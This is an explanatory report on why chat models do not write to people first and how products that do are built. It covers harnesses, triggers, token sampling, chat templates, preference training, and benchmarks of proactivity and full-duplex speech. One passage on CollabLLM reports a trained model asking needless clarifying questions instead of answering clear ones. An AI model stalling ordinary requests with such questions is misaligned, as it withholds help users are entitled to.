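# Why deployed language models do not initiate contact, and how systems that contact people first are built

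## What counts as making contact first

A large language model is a computer system that continues text. Most people use products built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, through a chat window. A person types, an answer appears, and nothing more happens until the person types again. A friend or colleague, by contrast, may write first because they remembered something or because news came in. Chat assistants have mostly not done this, partly because of the software around the model and partly because of how developers train the model. Since late 2026 some products do write to people first, so any claim on the subject has to specify whether it concerns the model, the chat window or the whole product.

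### One chat exchange, taken apart

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual page for programmers who build on Claude, shows a very short exchange. A program sends Anthropic's servers a request containing the words "Hello, Claude", labelled as the user's. The servers return "Hello!", labelled as the assistant's.

The *model* that produced that greeting is a trained neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the network marks the message as finished. Anthropic's record of the exchange lists 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens, including the labels for who is speaking, and gives the end of the assistant's turn as the reason for stopping. The *weights*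 are the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model. Training sets them, they normally stay fixed in use, and producing "Hello!" did not change them.

A *call* is one request that makes the model compute, and the *context* is all the text the model gets in that call. In Anthropic's example, the person next asks what language models are, so the second request holds three messages: the greeting, the reply and the new question. The program has to send the first two again because, by default, the servers do not keep the conversation between requests. The context has grown to 30 tokens, and the answer is 309 tokens long. A programmer can also write the earlier assistant messages by hand, as Anthropic does in this example, and the model will continue from them. A *turn* is one message in the conversation, marked as the user's or the assistant's. Anthropic trains its models on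 alternating user and assistant turns.

The *harness*, the software around the model, puts these requests together. It also calls the model, stores its notes, runs its tools (such as a web search or a calendar) and sends its messages. The term is new, and some people use it more broadly than others. Anthropic uses it for the system that processes inputs, coordinates tool calls and returns results. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes the operational configuration and the means by which a model keeps its state and resumes work. Some developers use a separate word, scaffolding, for the instructions and tool descriptions a model works from. This report uses "harness" in the broad sense, to mean everything except the model, because that is the simplest definition.

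According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, a model by itself has "no memory between calls, and no loop". The glossary also distinguishes the model from the harness and the product. When someone reports that ChatGPT texted them, a product sent the text. The harness called the model, the model supplied the words, and the harness passed them on to a phone.

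### The definition, and four triggers

A system initiates contact when it sends a person a message that was not immediately caused by a message from them. Work that stays on the machine doesn't count, so a program that sorts someone's papers overnight makes no contact until it tells them it has done so. A message with an older cause can still count. Nearly everything an assistant sends goes back to something its user once typed, if only while setting up the account, so a definition that ruled out all earlier causes would hardly ever apply.

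Researchers more often use a wider term, proactivity. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, define it as anticipatory behaviour meant to meet a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". Proactivity overlaps with making contact first, but the two are not the same. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent (a model together with its harness) to fix a parsing error, and the agent also repairs a second defect it finds in the same code. This is proactive, but it isn't first contact because the user was already expecting an answer. An alarm that the user set last night makes contact but anticipates nothing. Oh and colleagues also separate three levels of intervention. A system may prepare material without showing it, which involves no contact, or it may suggest something for review or carry out a change without asking again.

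For a system to write first, something other than a message from the user has to cause a call. Whatever causes a call is its *trigger*. A ten-day shopping scenario that Oh and colleagues wrote to test agents contains three of the four kinds:

- A user's message. On Monday at 18:00 a user named Jordan asks whether a certain computer monitor really costs £150.
- A timer the system set for itself. The shop's stock information becomes available at nine on Tuesday, so the agent ought to schedule a check while it answers on Monday. On Tuesday morning the harness calls the model again, although Jordan has written nothing more.
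- An outside event. On Friday evening Jordan adds photos of the delivery to a file, and the notification starts the agent. The photos show the wrong cable. On Sunday another notification arrives, because the shop has changed the listing and the same monitor now costs £135.

The fourth trigger is a schedule. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, is an early consumer example. It researches topics for the user, and Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that each day starts with a new set of updates.

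Oh and colleagues divide triggers a little differently, distinguishing user-triggered, event-triggered and agent-triggered work. In agent-triggered work, an "autonomous review" prompts the search for something useful to do. They have no separate class for work triggered by a schedule. This division suits their purpose, which is to describe how assistants find useful work, but it is less suited to the question of who writes first, because a model cannot begin a review on its own. In another of their examples, an agent reviews a user's unfinished paper while the user is busy writing code, and prepares missing material overnight. Some piece of software must have called the model to start that review, either on a schedule or in response to an event.

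A clock and a self-set timer work in much the same way, since each is a time stored in the harness. A developer or user sets a clock in advance, whereas the model sets a self-set timer through its output in an earlier call. Events and clocks can also overlap. Oh and colleagues describe a calendar notification, ten minutes before a meeting, that leads an agent to offer a recap of the previous meeting. The agent's harness receives the notification as an event, but a clock inside the calendar program triggered it. This overlap causes little confusion as long as it is clear which system's trigger is being described.

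A call also doesn't have to end in a message. Oh et al. include doing nothing further among the actions an agent can take at each step.

### Four hard cases

The definition is harder to apply when people and software each make some of the choices behind a message. It helps to ask who or what chose the topic, the timing and whether to send a message. Here, "the model chose" means that the model's output settled the matter, rather than a fixed rule or a specific instruction from a person.

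| Message | Topic | Moment | Act of sending | Initiated contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder the user ordered last week | User | User | User, by ordering it | Yes, barely |
| A follow-up question at the end of a reply | Model | User, by writing | User, by writing | No |
| A marketing message that a model worded and a rule sent | Company | Company, through the rule | Company, through the rule | Yes, by the product |
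| A warning about a bill nobody asked the system to watch | Model | The bill's arrival, then the model | Model | Yes |

The reminder meets the definition, though this may seem wrong, because last week's message caused it only through a stored time, and the user may have forgotten about the reminder by the time it comes. The Scheduled Tasks that OpenAI introduced with its ChatGPT Work agent in July 2026 can run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor for changes, so they cover both this case and some less obvious ones. The definition sets a low bar, which an alarm clock also meets for the same reason. The three choices separate an alarm clock from something closer to a colleague.

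A follow-up question does not count as making contact first. The model may steer the whole conversation, and a good question can keep a person typing for an hour, but each of the model's turns waits for one from the person. If the person closes the window, no second question follows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 describe a feature that is closer to making contact first, in which GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still working and then add further findings "without another prompt". This is still a reply, because the person's one message caused all of the text. Oh and colleagues also exclude clarifying questions from their subject, but because researchers usually treat ambiguous requests as a separate problem.

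Marketing messages are the easiest to mistake for contact that a model initiated. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, describes an assistant called Instinct that pinged its users from the start to tell them what it could do for them. He regards this kind of contact as the key to whether the new assistants succeed. But users cannot tell whether a model chose when to send a ping or the company scheduled the same ping for every new customer's second day. One way to tell would be to check whether a fixed template, sent without the model, would have reached the same person at the same minute. If so, the model contributed only the wording, and the company made the contact.

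The bill warning fails that test, because without the model nobody would have picked out the bill. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes something very similar in a real product. It says that "dots", which are always-on agents inside ChatGPT, will catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no figures on how often dots catch such increases. The user has still connected the apps and set what the dot may do by itself, but that is a general permission to look around, with no mention of the bill. The dots' listed tasks also include watching for apartments that fit the user's budget, which is closer to the ordered reminder, since the user presumably said they were looking for one.

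### An older meaning of initiative

The idea is much older than language models. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of what was then a new field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) named autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness as the four properties of a software agent. A reactive agent perceives its environment and responds promptly to changes in it. A pro-active agent also shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative". Oh and colleagues still base their definition on this one.

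For Wooldridge and Jennings, an agent's environment could be a user, other agents or the Internet. In their terms, the bill warning is at least partly reactive, because the system responded to a change in a bill. Writers on language models have since narrowed "reactive" to systems that start work only when a user asks, and the same warning is now a standard example of proactivity. The meaning of "proactive" has shifted from pursuing goals, in 1995, to mostly acting without a request.

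Both kinds of behaviour appear in a scene at the start of the 1995 survey. A user is editing a file when a digital assistant interrupts to report an email accepting the user's paper for a conference. "Without prompting", the assistant then looks into travel, and a little later it presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The interruption is initiated contact triggered by an event, and a fairly simple mail filter might manage it. The travel search shows initiative in the fuller sense, since it serves an aim the user never stated. The aim is still the user's, though, and whether a system could choose its own goals is a separate question.

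Wooldridge and Jennings also discuss an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. But Shoham wrote that this description "does not buy us anything", because everyone understands the mechanism well enough without it. Saying that a scheduled reminder decided to get in touch adds nothing for the same reason. The mechanism behind the bill warning can't be explained as briefly, so it is useful to say that the model chose the topic.

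### Speaking up and starting a conversation

Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, call a system proactive both when it starts an interaction and when it contributes unprompted during one. They connect proactivity to research on mixed initiative, in which a person and a system pass control back and forth, and on turn-taking, which here means working out when a system should speak although nobody has just spoken to it.

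Their own material shows why the second kind matters. A blind woman, whom they call Laura, looked for a stain on a blanket with the help of an AI voice agent that received her phone's camera feed. A few moments later she did the same task with an experienced sighted assistant over the phone. The search depended on the helper starting new actions based on what the camera showed, which the human did and the voice agent did not. The comparison rests on two recorded fragments with one participant, so it shows in detail what was missing but not how common the problem is.

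If the agent had called out when the stain came into view, it would have initiated contact by the letter of the definition, because a picture rather than Laura's words would have caused the remark. But the case is borderline, because Laura was already on the line and wanted help, and the camera was already feeding the system. When a system starts a conversation from nothing, no session is open, so the harness has to arrange for a call in some other way, and the person may be asleep, busy, or not want to hear from it.

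The answer to "Why don't language models write first?" depends on the kind of system. A bare model never writes first, because it computes nothing until software calls it. A plain chat window doesn't either, because its harness calls the model only after the user has sent something. Some products of late 2026 do write first. On 28 October, OpenAI began a test in the United States in which a dot "will also text you proactively". The more exact question is why bare models and plain chat windows don't write first, and what developers had to add to make products that do.

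## Why a language model does nothing between calls

A language model computes only while it is producing a reply, and no part of it runs between the end of that reply and the next message. This follows from the token-by-token loop that produced "Hello!" in Anthropic's example.

### One reply, step by step

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through one step of the calculation with a toy vocabulary of three words. (A real model typically chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.) Given the context "The dog chased", the network assigns each possible next token a score, with 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To get probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The software then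 draws one token at random with those probabilities. If it draws "cat", the text becomes "The dog chased cat", and the network runs again on all four words to score the candidates for the fifth.

In general, each step computes

*p*(next token | earlier tokens; weights)

where the vertical bar means "given". In terms of the scores, the probability of token *i* is

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ)

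where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, τ, is a number that the programmer sets. It is 1 in the example, and a lower value would make "cat" even more likely. The scores themselves depend only on the earlier tokens and the weights.

Elapsed time is not an input to this computation. In Krishnamurthy's notation, *t* counts tokens. Given the same text, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token whether a person replies after ten seconds or two days. The delay can affect them only if the harness writes the date or time into the context. Some developers do this, and OpenAI's guide to prompt caching advises them to put timestamps towards the end of a prompt.

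The calculation also has no way to wait, because it always produces a set of probabilities for the next token. Even a timer that the model sets runs in the harness.

A reply ends when the software draws a stop marker, which is one of the tokens in the vocabulary. The network gives this marker a probability at every step, as it does every other token. Programmers usually set a maximum length too, in case the marker is never drawn. Ordinary code outside the network runs the loop, draws the tokens and ends the reply. In nanoGPT, a small teaching version of a language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, this code is only a few lines long.

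Even if the code ignored the stop marker and kept running the model, the model wouldn't start a new conversation. Derek Shiller points out in an article from the think tank Rethink Priorities that a chat model predicts the whole script of a dialogue, including the user's lines. A model that ran past the end of its own turn would most likely write the user's next message.

### What survives, and what the hardware does meanwhile

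Most of what survives between calls is text. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Either the programmer's software sends the old messages again, as in Anthropic's "Hello, Claude" example, or OpenAI stores them and adds them to the next request itself. OpenAI keeps single responses for 30 days by default, but this limit does not apply to conversations a programmer has chosen to save. OpenAI charges for the earlier messages again as input to each new request, even though storing them can make a model seem to remember.

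Some of the computation can also outlast a call. For each token, the network computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on the text up to that point, so software can save them and reuse them as more text is added. Providers also save them between calls, and charge less when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. For ten requests that share a beginning, OpenAI calculates that the shared part costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times.

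These saved results can fill several gigabytes for a large model and a long text, and providers do not promise to keep them for long. For its newer models, OpenAI guarantees 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a choice of five minutes or one hour. The saved results are only numbers in a machine's memory, and they make the next reply faster and cheaper without changing what the model computes. If they have expired, the next call computes them again from the text, so a person who comes back after two days might notice a slightly slower start.

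Meanwhile, the processors are handling other people's requests. A company could in principle start a separate copy of the model for each customer and leave it on dedicated machines until the customer wrote again, but Rethink Priorities explains that the hardware is much too expensive for this. By its figures, an Nvidia H100 processor costs about $25,000 and has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, take up 350 gigabytes. A model of that size would need at least five such processors for each customer, and they would sit idle between messages.

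Each group of processors handles many requests at practically the same time. The weights are the same for every user and only the contexts differ, so the software can put a batch of different conversations through the network together. Another program, a load balancer, sends each new request to whichever group has room, so two replies in one conversation may come from different machines. Rethink Priorities compares the arrangement to an agency of identical writers, any of whom may pick up the next line of a script. If a conversation lasts for weeks, the company might replace the model with a newer version partway through, and the new version would continue from the same text.

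Rethink Priorities calls many of these details educated guesses, since companies publish little about how they run their servers. But OpenAI's caching guide supports the point about routing. The saved results sit on individual machines, and OpenAI routes requests partly by how busy each machine is, so a request can go to a machine that doesn't have them.

So no copy of the model waits for a particular user. Anthropic's pricing for agents that run on its servers is consistent with this. A session costs $0.08 an hour while it is running, and Anthropic does not charge this fee while the session is idle, waiting for the user's next message.

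### Fifteen seconds in two days

Suppose an assistant sends someone three replies over two days, each 400 tokens long, or about 300 words. At 80 tokens a second, the model generates each reply in five seconds. It therefore spends 15 seconds of the two days generating text for this person, or about one second in every 11,500. Even during those 15 seconds, the processors are probably also working on other people's requests.

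Eighty tokens a second is a realistic speed, though a little fast for some of the largest models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, writes 78.1 tokens a second. The independent tests in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* measured speeds from 55 to 69, depending on the model's settings. Specialised services can be much faster, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced one that reaches 750. The three replies would take 22 seconds at the slowest of these speeds and less than two at the fastest. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but even if this made each reply ten times as long, a model writing eighty tokens a second would work for two and a half minutes in two days.

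Now suppose the model wrote for the same person without a pause. At 80 tokens a second it would produce 6,912,000 tokens a day. At Anthropic's list prices in late 2026, that output would cost:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One day without pause | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $276 | $8,294 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $138 | $4,147 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $69 | $2,074 |
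| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $3.46 | $104 |

The three replies, by comparison, would cost about five cents on Fable 5.2. The table shows what a customer would pay, which may be well above what the computing costs Anthropic, and it leaves out the charge for text the model reads. Prices are also falling. Output from the previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $50 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that isn't urgent, which would presumably include a background monologue.

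At the low end of the price range, the expense of running a model continuously is not prohibitive. A bigger problem is that the model would have very little to write about. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so unless the harness adds something from outside, such as a new email, the model would only elaborate on its own earlier text. Most current Claude models can take in a million tokens at once, and at 80 tokens a second the output alone would fill that space in about three and a half hours. The harness would then have to cut or summarise the text before the model could continue. It is more sensible to call the model now and then with new information, which usually costs far less.

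### The argument from architecture

These facts suggest a short explanation of why chat assistants don't write first:

1. A model computes only when software calls it.
2. A chat product calls its model only when the user sends a message.
3. So a chat product never writes first.

The conclusion follows, and both premises are true for a plain chat window. It is less clear that the model's architecture explains why it does not initiate contact.

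Like every other program, a language model runs only when software calls it. That requirement alone doesn't stop a program from contacting people first. An alarm app does nothing until the phone's operating system starts it at the set time, and a mail program handles a new email only after a signal from the network. Both still reach people who weren't asking for anything at that moment.

A chat window stays quiet because only the user's message causes a call to the model, and whoever built the product could have arranged this differently. In *Turn-based interaction in LLMs is a design decision* (2025), Carrigan describes turn-taking as "a question of interface rather than underlying structure" and imagines a constant companion on the phone that prompts the user. His blog post is short and gives no technical argument, but more technical writers agree with him. Rethink Priorities finds "no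 strict technical reason" for the usual arrangement and notes that the user and the model could even alternate word by word. Krishnamurthy remarks that the user's prompt has no special status once generation starts, because it is just the beginning of the text. The model does need some earlier tokens, but a harness can take them from a calendar or a price list as easily as from a person.

OpenAI lets developers call a model before the user has written anything. An application can send its instructions and reference material while it is starting up, and the model processes them and saves the intermediate results so that the first reply comes faster. This call produces no text, but the developer can also send an ordinary request at nine in the morning and forward the output to someone's phone, without changing the model. A far more capable model behind a plain chat window would still produce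 nothing until the user typed something.

Someone who thinks the architecture matters more does have a good answer to this. An alarm program contains its own instruction to ring at seven o'clock, even if it relies on the operating system to wake it. A model contains nothing of the kind, and nothing in it changes between calls. Suppose a man mentions to a friend on Monday that he has a job interview on Wednesday, and on Wednesday the friend suddenly thinks of it and writes to him. Something went on in the friend's head in between. In a model, nothing would have. If the harness called it on Wednesday with Monday's conversation and no date, it would compute the same probabilities as on Monday night. A wake-up call alone is therefore not enough, and the harness also has to supply something new for the model to work on. (Speech models that listen and talk at once come closer to running without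 gaps, though software still has to feed them the sound.)

On this view, a language model doesn't contact anyone unless developers build something more. Nobody had to decide that early chat products shouldn't contact users first. That seems right, so "choice" is a slightly misleading word for how those products worked, which was probably as much a default as a decision.

Still, the reply supports a weaker conclusion than the argument was meant to prove. It explains why a model never writes first by itself and why the harness has to initiate contact, but it doesn't show that initiating contact is difficult. For the interview, the harness would need to store a note on Monday and call the model on Wednesday with the note and the date in its context. If the model had been trained to write without a user's message to answer, it could then produce "How did it go?" The man reading the message could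 not tell that the model had remembered the interview during the call rather than at some point in the two days before it.

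## How training in turns teaches a model to wait

A language model can easily write "How did it go?", but chat training gives it very little practice at asking this unprompted. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text, and then train it further on conversations. In most of these, the user speaks first and the assistant answers.

### The format of a conversation

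A model reads one long string of tokens, so the string needs markers to show where each turn begins and whose it is. A *chat template* is a small program that adds these markers as it combines a list of messages into a single text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints a template and applies it to an example in which the developer tells the model to answer like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The system turn, which holds the developer's instructions, comes first, followed by the user's turn. Each has a marker at its start and another at its end. The text finishes with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker.

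So the software starts the assistant's turn by writing the marker that opens it. The model determines only the words that follow and where they stop.

Lambert's template also checks the order of the messages. After an optional system turn, the user has to come first, and user and assistant must then alternate, or the program stops with an error. This rule excludes the job interview from the previous section as a training example, because the assistant's last message on Monday and its question on Wednesday would be two assistant turns in a row. The template also has no field for the time of a message, though a developer can put the date in the system turn. Other templates differ, and many add markers for tool use, so not every developer applies so strict a rule.

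### Which tokens count

The first stage of chat training, instruction tuning, has the model imitate example conversations. The objective is the same as in earlier training, which is to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next, except that developers usually leave the user's tokens out of the sum:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; weights)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the assistant wrote it and 0 otherwise. This is called loss masking. The model still reads the user's message, and the message still affects what it predicts, but predicting the message itself badly costs nothing. In longer conversations some developers score every assistant turn and others only the last. For a single question and answer, the usual arrangement is:

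| Part of the text | Who supplies it in use | Counts in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Harness | No |
| The user's message | User | No |
| Marker that ends the user's turn | Harness | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Harness | No |
| The reply | Model | Yes |
| Marker that ends the reply | Model | Yes |

The last row is where a model learns to hand over to the user. Lambert suggests an exercise in which the reader trains a small base model on a public set of conversations and watches it change. At first the model rambles, repeats the question and writes garbled role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops. It has learned to end its turn, and the harness does the waiting. Nothing between the end of one reply and the start of the next counts in the loss, so this training doesn't teach the model how long a pause should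 last or when to break it.

The model also gets little practice in saying nothing. It could do this by producing the end marker as its first token, which would leave the reply empty. But a collection of questions and good answers will contain hardly any empty answers or assistant turns that follow two days of silence. This is an inference from the format rather than a count. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies typically keep these datasets private even when they publish a model's weights.

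### Rewarding the next reply

Developers then usually train the model on preferences. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]))

Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 11 and 10, because only the difference matters. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty if it becomes too different from its starting version.

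Both candidates answer the same prompt at the same moment, so the comparison can't reward sending a message later, when it would be welcome. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. A question that would improve the conversation three turns later is therefore rewarded only for how useful it seems now. Some developers do train over several turns.

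*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes models passive. In one of its examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, without checking whether the user wants this. The user later objects to some of these changes, but the final code is still wrong. Yet the first reply earns a higher reward for helpfulness than one asking what the user wants, because it looks more complete.

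Their alternative scores a reply by the conversations it leads to:

MR(*m*) = E[ *R*(whole conversation | *g*) ]

where MR is the multi-turn reward, *m* is the reply, *g* is the user's goal, and E means an average over ways the conversation might continue. *R* combines success at the task, a judge model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for length. To get the continuations, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way on document editing, coding and mathematics.

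The best trained version did 18.5% better at the tasks on average than the same model merely prompted to be proactive, and its interactivity rating was 46.3% higher. These are relative gains on low scores; accuracy in mathematics, for instance, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Another comparison supports the diagnosis more directly, because it shows that the longer horizon mattered as well as the choice of what to reward. When the researchers applied the same measures to the immediate reply, without looking ahead, the model did worse at editing documents.

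In an online study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the unmodified model, a prompted version of it or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the unmodified one. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

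The trained model had a milder form of the same fault. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, compared with about 16% for the original Llama. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the original. It took more initiative but also asked more needless questions, which would be a worse fault in a system that can also phone people.

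None of these questions initiated contact. The simulation always supplied another user turn, so the model never had the option of writing before one arrived. CollabLLM is good evidence that a reward's horizon affects how much initiative a model takes after somebody writes to it, but it doesn't show what the model would do if nobody had written.

### Asking now for something needed later

The benchmark ATRBench extends the horizon across separate sessions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. An agent that doesn't ask will later accept an invitation to such an event on the user's behalf.

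The benchmark has 20 invented users with 284 hidden rules of this kind between them, and ties each rule to one later task. The agent first helps a simulated user with everyday jobs such as travel, shopping and scheduling, over about 28 sessions per user. The user reveals a rule only if the agent asks a question that two other models match to it. The user then goes offline, and the agent must handle the later tasks using only the record of the earlier sessions. A program checks whether the agent's first relevant decision in each task follows the rule.

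The researchers ran eight models in four conditions:

| What the agent got | Later tasks handled correctly (range over eight models) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| General advice that it may ask about standing preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| An instruction to ask one such question in every session | 18.2–32.1% |
| The relevant preference itself | 82.5–96.7% |

Agents that were given the preference were 62.1 to 76.6 points more accurate than agents given no instruction. Prompting closed at most 15.5% of that gap, so the agents could generally use the information but had failed to get it.

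Asking too rarely explains part of the failure. With general advice, six of the eight models averaged at most 0.14 such questions per session, or about one every seven sessions. Choosing the right question was evidently harder than asking one. Under the stricter instruction, seven of the eight averaged about one question per session, but only 6.0 to 10.4% of their questions matched a hidden rule.

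The benchmark also makes the choice difficult on purpose. Its designers picked rules that a sensible agent wouldn't guess, and they discarded later tasks that a model could usually get right without the rule. They wrote the everyday sessions without reference to the rules, and more than a quarter of the rules govern a kind of action that no selected session called for. A thoughtful human assistant would probably miss many of these rules too. The eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors, which may ask better questions.

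ATRBench offers only a little indirect evidence about opening a conversation. In its tests, the user is already there and a call is already under way, so asking takes one more sentence. To open a session, a system also needs a trigger and some reason to think that the moment is a good one. An agent could ask perfect questions and still never write first, which even a simple reminder app does without asking any questions. The low scores are what one would expect from models that developers trained to finish the task in front of them. But unlike CollabLLM, ATRBench compares finished models without varying their training, so it can't show that chat training is the cause.

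### Training a model on silence

*Beyond Turn-taking* (Kim, Chang and Bak, 2025) introduces OverlapBot, a text chatbot that does not strictly alternate turns with the user. It sees the user's words as they are typed and can respond before the user presses Enter. Its model first outputs a label for either waiting or overlapping. If the label is for overlapping, the model outputs a second label, for either a sign of attention such as "yeah" or an early answer, and then the words themselves. Because waiting is an output, training can score it like any other.

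To train this, the researchers used transcripts of 1,155 telephone conversations, in which people often murmur agreement while the other person is talking. They also cut ordinary instructions off partway through and inserted a label at that point. On test examples, the resulting model, based on the small Llama3-8B, chose correctly between waiting and overlapping 67% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 50% of the time, no better than chance.

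Eighteen people then talked to OverlapBot and to a conventional chatbot for ten minutes each. They sent OverlapBot an average of 13.0 messages and received 16.9, compared with 7.6 sent and 7.3 received in the conventional chat, so messages no longer came one for one. Participants tended to find OverlapBot more like a person, though one compared it to "an annoying friend who interrupts". The conventional chatbot ran on Llama without the extra training, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference.

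This approach has gone much further in speech. A *full-duplex* speech model listens and speaks at the same time. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), the laboratory Kyutai presented an influential early one, Moshi, in July 2024 and released its weights that September. By 2025 researchers had a benchmark for turn-taking in such models, Full-Duplex-Bench. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, cites three models from 2026: PersonaPlex, BayLing-Duplex and DuplexSLA.

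Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a company announcement from May 2026, gives a clear account of how one of these systems handles time. The model works in slices of 200 milliseconds. It takes in a fifth of a second of sound, video or text, generates a fifth of a second of output, and goes on to the next slice. In outline, each step computes

*p*(*o*ₖ | *i*₁, …, *i*ₖ, *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ₋₁; weights)

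where *k* counts slices, *i* is what comes in and *o* is what goes out. One possible value of *o* is silence.

Suppose a developer trains such a model on a ten-minute phone call, with each speaker on a separate track. The call contains 3,000 slices. If the speaker the model is learning to imitate talks for four minutes, the correct output is silence in the other 1,800 slices. More than half of the training examples therefore teach the model to say nothing, which an ordinary chat dataset almost never does. The silent slices also stay in the context, where 20 of them amount to four seconds, so the model can use elapsed time.

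Thinking Machines illustrates the difference with a person who asks a voice assistant to count their push-ups. A system that waits for speech might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay quiet, because its harness responds only to speech. The blind woman in the study by Rudaz and colleagues had much the same problem when she searched for a stain with a voice agent. In one of the company's tests, the model watches a video and must stay silent until the answer to a question appears. Wrong answers lose points, and a model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100. The company reports that none of the existing models it compared could meaningfully perform its visual tests, because they stayed silent or answered wrongly. It chose and adapted these tests itself, and ran them before OpenAI described its own full-duplex system that summer.

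GPT-Live now runs ChatGPT's voice mode. Earlier versions of the voice mode relied on a turn detector, a tiny separate model that guessed when the user had finished. It cut people off when it guessed too early and made the reply feel slow when it guessed too late. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the new voice model hears the audio continuously and needs no detector. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* says the model chooses "many times per second" whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* cites OpenAI figures showing that people preferred it to the older voice mode in 75.7% of cases. The rest of ChatGPT still needs turns, so a server splits the overlapping speech into separate messages for the screen and the records.

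Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, released on 30 November 2026, likewise puts the user's speech and the model's own speaking state on one timeline. In tests reported in 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model took over correctly in 99.2% of smooth handovers and kept speaking 96.9% of the time when the user only made a noise of agreement.

Those figures are impressive, but they measure turn-taking in a conversation that somebody else started. Speaking up because the situation calls for it is harder, as *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) concludes.

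These models also still depend on their harness. A GPT-Live session begins only when the user clicks a button. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists a price of $0.05 a minute, so a session left open all day would cost a developer $72. Two days at five slices a second would come to 864,000 slices, and Thinking Machines says that very long sessions still need careful management of the context. For a question about Wednesday's interview, one well-timed call would be far cheaper than a session left open since Monday.

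### What a chat model does when nobody has written

A chat assistant may not write first because nothing calls the model, as the argument from architecture holds, or because training has given the model a habit of waiting for the user. To test which explanation is right, one can call a chat-trained model without a user's message and see what it does. If the habit keeps it quiet, it should produce little or nothing.

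Xu and colleagues ran something close to this experiment, although their goal was to produce cheap training data. They gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat-trained model, a text that stopped right after the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question. They repeated this to collect 4 million questions, along with the model's answers. In the dataset they made with the larger of two Llama-3 models, more than half the questions were requests for information.

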